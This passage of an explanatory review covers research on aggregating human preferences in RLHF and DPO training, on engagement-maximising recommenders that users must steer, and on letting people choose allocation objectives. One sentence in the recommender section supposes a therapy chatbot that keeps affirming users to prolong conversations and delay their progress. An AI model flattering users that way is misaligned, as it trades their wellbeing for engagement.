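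Shirali and colleagues tested how often the ranking could change with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and grouping respondents by party leaning. For 306 questions (20 percent), changing how often each option is sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top choice. In half of the 306, moving less than 0.23 of the sampling probability between options was enough. On a question about buying an electric vehicle, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first.

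These figures show how often a ranking is vulnerable. The researchers searched for the smallest change that would alter it, and real datasets may not vary in that way. On most questions, the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed, possibly because the parties gave similar answers. The rewards are also rough estimates, because the researchers inferred them from the share of each party that chose an option. If 80 percent of Republicans chose an option, it counts as a strong preference shared by all Republicans, which repeats within each party the assumption that the paper criticises.

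The Borda result also assumes that training can give every response its own reward, but real models have to generalise from some responses to others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when rewards must be a linear function of a response's features, training can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Many developers also reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training, which replaces the Borda count with a count of how many other responses each one beats.

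### What developers need to know about annotators

No better way of training on the same data can solve this problem if the comparisons are anonymous. In the example with the offensive response, 56 percent of choices go to the second response although its average reward is lower. If everyone mildly preferred the second response, by 0.24 points, it would still get 56 percent of choices, but its average reward would be higher. The data are identical in both cases, but the responses should be ranked in opposite orders.

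Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had proved a version of this for people who always choose the response with the higher reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to the Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues extended it further, to any continuous preference model, and showed that no method can guarantee finding the average-reward ranking even slightly more often than guessing would. Halpern and colleagues describe one exception, in which the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in rewards. Averaging people's choices then preserves the average-reward ranking, but rewards must stay within a limited range because a probability cannot exceed 1.

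#### Two labels from the same person

Even a little information about annotators helps, such as which labels came from the same person. Suppose annotators split 50–50 between two responses. If everyone is undecided and picks at random, two answers from the same person will agree half of the time. If half of the people always choose one response and half always choose the other, the two answers will always agree. These cases look the same when labels are anonymous, so measuring how much people differ requires linking the labels from each person.

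Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Let Δ be the average difference in reward between two responses and V the variance of that difference across people. The share of people who prefer the second response is approximately

σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO keeps only σ(Δ). The corrected version adds the other term, with V estimated from pairs of labels that came from the same person. The two labels can concern different prompts, because a separate model learns from them how one person's choices go together.

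The correction is only approximate. In the summaries example, σ(Δ) predicts that 42 percent will choose medium over short. With the exact value of V, the correction raises this to 49 percent, but the true figure is 50.3. The corrected formula still predicts a share above 50 percent only if medium has a higher reward than short, so the ranking stays wrong. The correction did better in a small artificial environment, also with three types. There, DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the best policy favoured those that the two outer types liked most. The corrected version came closer to the best policy, and closer still when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory prescribes.

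#### Labels from every type

With much richer data, a *consistent* method is possible, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit. If one person of each type labels every pair of responses, training uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

This works because multiplying the types' odds adds their reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a type's odds of choosing medium over short are e raised to its reward for medium minus its reward for short. The odds of a unanimous vote for medium, compared with a unanimous vote for short, are the product of the types' odds: e¹ · e⁻³ · e¹ = e⁻¹. Unanimous votes therefore favour short by 2.7 to 1, in line with its higher average reward. Dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the average difference, and a small change to DPO's formula builds in that division.

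The method needs a lot of data because unanimous votes are rare. In this example, the three types agree about medium and short only 9 percent of the time. If each type is evenly split and labels independently, three types agree on a quarter of the pairs, and ten types agree on about one pair in 500.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no better formula of this kind exists for four or more equally common types. Any loss (the quantity training minimises) that leads directly to the right policy must ignore every pair with a disagreement. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a loss that depends on the responses only through the probabilities π and π_ref give them.

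Disagreements do contain useful information, however, and developers can use it if they give up direct training. They can fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the models' rewards, relabel the comparisons using those averages and then run DPO. This method is consistent, uses all the data and doesn't require different types to label the same pairs. But developers need to know each annotator's type, and to train and store a model for every type. For more than a handful of types, this method looks more practical than direct training, and Shirali and colleagues also suggest it may be.

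#### A test on a language model

The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with about 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses for training and 17,000 for testing. They replaced the original labels with labels from three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Then they measured how often the trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the average reward.

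| | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain appeared in all five repetitions for both kinds of model, though for policies it ranged from 1 to almost 9 percentage points. But the experiment does not show which method would do better with the same number of labels. Both methods had the same number of training examples, because the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. If each type were equally likely to choose either response, each unanimous example would take 12 labels on average, compared with one for standard DPO. Redrawing may also work less well outside a simulation, since real annotators who see the same pair again may repeat their answer.

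### How much welfare is at stake

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), studies how much is lost by training on anonymous comparisons anyway. It uses a measure from social choice called *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward the trained policy achieves. Rewards are restricted to between 0 and 1, which excludes extreme cases like the 10.5-point objection. A number η describes how reliably people choose the response they prefer.

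As Halpern and colleagues summarise the results, any method that gets one comparison from each annotator has a distortion of at least about η/2 when η is large. Choosing the Borda winner has a distortion of at least about η, and possibly up to the order of η². More reliable choices increase distortion because people who always choose what they prefer give the same answer whether they care a little or a lot.

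Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. It achieves the lower figure, which is the best possible worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't recover the average reward in every case. In the summaries example, medium beats both alternatives, so Nash learning would choose it too.

Other researchers collect more information or use several rewards instead of one. Chidambaram and colleagues show that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden types where two-way comparisons cannot. Halpern and colleagues also mention the time people take to answer, which can indicate how strongly they feel. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) learn several reward functions without knowing who the annotators are, and each function leads to its own policy.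 This preserves disagreement, but someone still has to decide which policy a user gets.

### Objections to averaging preferences

Averaging requires comparing how strongly different people feel. The Bradley-Terry model allows this by inferring the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they choose. In the model, a 1-point difference between two responses always means a 73 percent chance of choosing the better one. Someone who answers carefully will therefore seem to care more than someone who is distracted, even if they care equally. Annotators could also exploit this by answering more consistently than their preferences warrant. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats such strategic reporting as a central problem when groups compete to influence a model. None of the methods in Shirali's paper guards against it.

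People may also reject averaging on principle. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would choose the first. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing a rule is a social decision as well as a technical one, and that a decision-maker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their theorem allows unequal weights but does not determine what they should be.

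A deeper objection is that preferences may be the wrong target. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that people may sometimes have no stable reward function to learn, in which case developers would have to define their aim in terms of choice probabilities. (A separate paper by Shirali studies users whose own behaviour is inconsistent.) They also think nobody should use a trained policy to find out or represent what the public wants, even when averaging is appropriate and the estimates are consistent. The policy may reproduce patterns in people's choices without reflecting their interests or values, so they regard it only as "a functional tool for decision-making".

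## Learning what people want from their behaviour and by asking them

Annotators who compare two responses know they are being asked for their opinion, but recommender systems learn mostly from what people click and how long they stay. People often stay longer with things they value less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what such users would have to do to get better recommendations from an algorithm that maximises engagement.

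### A game between users and an algorithm

The model builds on work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in which two mental processes control a user's behaviour. A deliberate "system 2" determines whether she engages with a recommended item, and an impulsive "system 1" determines for how long. The user's reward depends on the item, while the platform profits from the time she spends. Her preferences are inconsistent if the item she would spend the most time on is not the one she values most.

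In one of Shirali's examples, a user opens a music service at work to listen to calm music. She is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are engaging but distract her. Once she starts one, she lets the service keep playing, so the platform gains more by recommending X. X's music is the tempting content, a, and calm music is the content she values more, b. In the evening she may prefer X, so a user's type in this model depends on what she wants in a given session. Chatbots can create the same conflict. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming its users may prolong their conversations and delay their progress.

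Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Earlier models usually had the platform commit first, but here the users do. Each type of user commits to a probability of accepting each kind of content. The algorithm has all these probabilities and recommends content to maximise expected engagement. It has to estimate a new visitor's type, and updates that estimate after each acceptance or refusal.

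### The steerable set

The user at work has to reject X's music often enough to make it less profitable than calm music. If X's music holds her attention twice as long as calm music, she must accept it less than half the time. The first recommendation also depends on other users, because the algorithm can't yet tell users apart. Shirali proves that each type of user pushes the algorithm towards a or b with a strength that depends on the type's share of users and its strategy, and that the sum of these pushes decides the recommendation.

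The *steerable set* contains every probability of accepting a that is low enough for her type to tip the sum towards b. If the set isn't empty, she commits to one of these probabilities and the algorithm starts with calm music. She never has to refuse anything, so it doesn't matter how far ahead she looks.

A simple calculation shows how easily the set can be empty. Suppose everyone spends two minutes on each recommendation of X's music that they accept and one minute on each recommendation of calm music. The algorithm gives each step 90 percent of the weight of the step before. Users at work always refuse X, while X's fans accept everything. Starting with calm music yields a weighted total of 10 minutes from either type, because nobody refuses it and so the algorithm learns nothing about who is listening. Starting with X yields 20 minutes from a fan and 9 from a user at work, who refuses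 once and then gets calm music. Trying X first therefore gains 10 minutes with a fan and loses 1 with a user at work, so the algorithm will do it unless at least 10 in every 11 users are at work. If the algorithm considered only the current step, it would start with calm music when at least half of users were at work.

### How far ahead a user must look

If the steerable set is empty, the algorithm starts with a. The user can accept it, in which case it keeps coming, or refuse it and get b from then on. Refusing costs her the reward r(a) once and gains her r(b) − r(a) at every later step. If she multiplies the weight of each successive step by γ, accepting is worth r(a)/(1 − γ) in total and refusing is worth γ · r(b)/(1 − γ). She refuses only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b), which is the same as

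1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

The left side is her *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps she takes into account. With rewards of 10 for b and 9 for a, it must exceed 10 steps, because she gives up 9 now to gain 1 per step later. With rewards of 10 and 5, it must exceed only 2 steps. Below the threshold she accepts a every time, and her loss compared with a patient user grows with each step, whereas above it her loss stays fixed however long the session lasts.

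This measure of the burden is highest when the two kinds of content are almost equally good, which is also when accepting the worse kind, a, loses the least reward per step. Over 20 steps, a user with rewards of 10 and 9 gets 180 by always accepting a and 190 by refusing it once. With rewards of 10 and 5, the totals are 100 and 190, but even a fairly short-sighted user will refuse. So in the model, users most easily escape the recommendations that harm them most. This is less reassuring for people with compulsive habits, because system 2 has complete control in the model over whether to engage.

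### A small costly signal

Shirali then adds a button that lets the user show disinterest at a small inconvenience c, such as an extra click. The user no longer has to refuse a just to reveal her type. But if she pressed the button and still accepted X's music every time, the algorithm would keep recommending X because she would stay longer.

Let k be the time she spends on b divided by the time she spends on a. Her best strategy, if she looks far enough ahead, is to press the button whenever a appears and accept a with probability k. At that rate a earns the platform no more than b, so the algorithm can switch to b. Her first encounter with a now brings k · r(a) − c on average instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls to

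(r(b) − (k · r(a) − c))/(r(b) − r(a)).

If the rewards are 10 and 9, *a* holds her attention twice as long (k = 1/2), and the cost is 0.5, this is 6 steps instead of 10.

| Rewards of b and a | Time on a compared with b | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 2 times | 10 | 6 |
| 10 and 9 | 4 times | 10 | 8.25 |
| 10 and 5 | 2 times | 2 | 1.6 |

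The result requires c to be less than k · r(a), or 4.5 in the first row. The button helps less as the tempting content becomes more tempting, because the user must then turn it down more often. The cost does no good in this formula, since the horizon in the first row falls to 5.5 as the cost approaches zero. Shirali assumes that nobody presses the button for the content they value most, so the cost isn't needed to keep people honest.

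A platform that maximises engagement has little reason to add such a button, because users with horizons between 6 and 10 steps would switch from content that holds them for two minutes to content that holds them for one. Shirali mentions another remedy, which is to change the platform's objective, for example to long-term returns or to how much it enriches users' lives, but a platform would often have to infer these from behaviour too.

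### Evidence from real users

Shirali did not test the model on real users. The model has only two kinds of content, users who know their own rewards, an algorithm with full information about their strategies, and no content creators who might adapt what they produce. It also treats each type of user as a single player, so if one user starts refusing X's music while others like her keep accepting it, the algorithm has no basis for interpreting her refusal. The threshold would therefore work only if all users of her type followed it.

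There is good evidence that people try to influence their recommendations. In a large online survey, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023, *Recommending to Strategic Users*) found that users choose content partly to affect what they will see later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*) measured this behaviour in an experiment in which 750 people used a music player the researchers had built. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes gave 1.9 times as many of them as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported acting strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

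These findings count against *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), which predicted that users would behave strategically only to a fairly limited extent, if at all. But they support only part of Shirali's model. Cen and colleagues kept the recommendations independent of what participants did, so the experiment could not show whether anyone succeeded in steering them. Pressing "like" also takes less self-control than turning down a favourite singer. Finally, the researchers did not study inconsistent preferences, which they distinguish from the behaviour they measured.

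Strategic behaviour by users can benefit the platform too. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user skips some comedy videos she enjoys because clicking on them would mislead the algorithm about her taste, and both she and the platform end up better off. Haupt and colleagues study users who exaggerate their distinctive tastes. According to a summary from Caltech's Linde Institute, one remedy they propose is for platforms to tell users that they won't base recommendations on content that everyone likes. Better communication can help in these cases because both sides benefit from accurate recommendations. In Shirali's case, by contrast, the platform loses viewing or listening time if the user succeeds.

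Real systems may also respond more slowly than the one in the model, where a single refusal can be enough. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a brief change to the content users saw raised their engagement long after the change ended. It explains this with a model in which ordinary feedback can be too weak to change a recommender's behaviour, but the feedback from the intervention was strong enough. If that explanation is right, a user may have to refuse tempting content many times before the recommender changes, and would need a longer horizon than Shirali's formula gives.

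Other recent work questions whether behaviour alone can ever show what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that finding out what people prefer requires "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion".

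### Asking people about the objective

In earlier work on dividing up goods, Shirali had studied a more direct approach. A planner usually chooses the objective, such as the greatest total benefit, and people report only how much they value each item. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) propose asking people about the objective as well. The planner offers a set of possible objectives, and each person says how much weight to give each one. The planner uses these answers to score every possible allocation from each person's point of view, then picks the one with the highest total score.

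They work out the case of people who dislike inequality. Besides the value of each item, each person reports a number α for how much they mind having less than others and a number β for how much they mind having more. Their score, taken from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, is

v = u − α · (how far others are ahead) − β · (how far others are behind),

where u is the value of what they receive, and both gaps are averages over everyone else.

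Suppose Ana values a block of tutoring hours at 100 and Ben values it at 90. A planner who maximises total value gives Ana everything. If Ana reports a β of 0.05 and Ben an α of 0.10, the inequality lowers this allocation's total score from 100 to 85. The best allocation under the new objective divides the hours so that each person gets a value of about 47. This lowers total value from 100 to about 95 but raises the total score from 85 to about 95. If Ben valued the hours at only 70, Ana would still get them all, because the value lost by sharing would outweigh the reduction in inequality.

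Shirali and colleagues prove that the largest possible share of total value lost grows in proportion to people's dislike of inequality and does not depend on the number of people. By contrast, they note, the loss from imposing some standard fairness rules can grow with the number of people. If people's valuations are independent and sufficiently spread out, the bound on the expected loss is proportional to the square of their dislike of inequality, so halving the dislike cuts the bound to a quarter.

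They also show that the gain can be arbitrarily large compared with the loss. This is weaker support than it appears, because the gain and the loss are measured differently. The gain is in the total score, which the new allocation maximises by design, so it can never be negative. Individuals can also lose a lot. Ana loses more than half of her benefit, and in the worst case one person's benefit shrinks by a factor close to the number of people. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the standard allocation may be the problem in such cases, since it can give one person nearly everything because they value the goods slightly more than others do.

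The paper is theoretical, and they did not try the questions on anyone. The method assumes that people can express their dislike of inequality as a number, although the planner might be able to estimate it from rankings. The main results also assume that people answer honestly, but people may have reason not to. If Ben values the hours at 70 and raises his reported α from 0.10 to 0.13, his share of them rises from zero to 59 percent. An appendix describes payment rules that make honesty the best strategy or limit how much people gain by misreporting their values, but a planner could hardly charge people for help they need because they are poor.

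In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use school assignment to argue that satisfying individual preferences can hinder social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Shirali and colleagues think their own framework fits this suggestion because it lets people state preferences about social outcomes as well as about what they receive. However, the planner still chooses which objectives to offer, so someone who rejects all of them has no way to say so.
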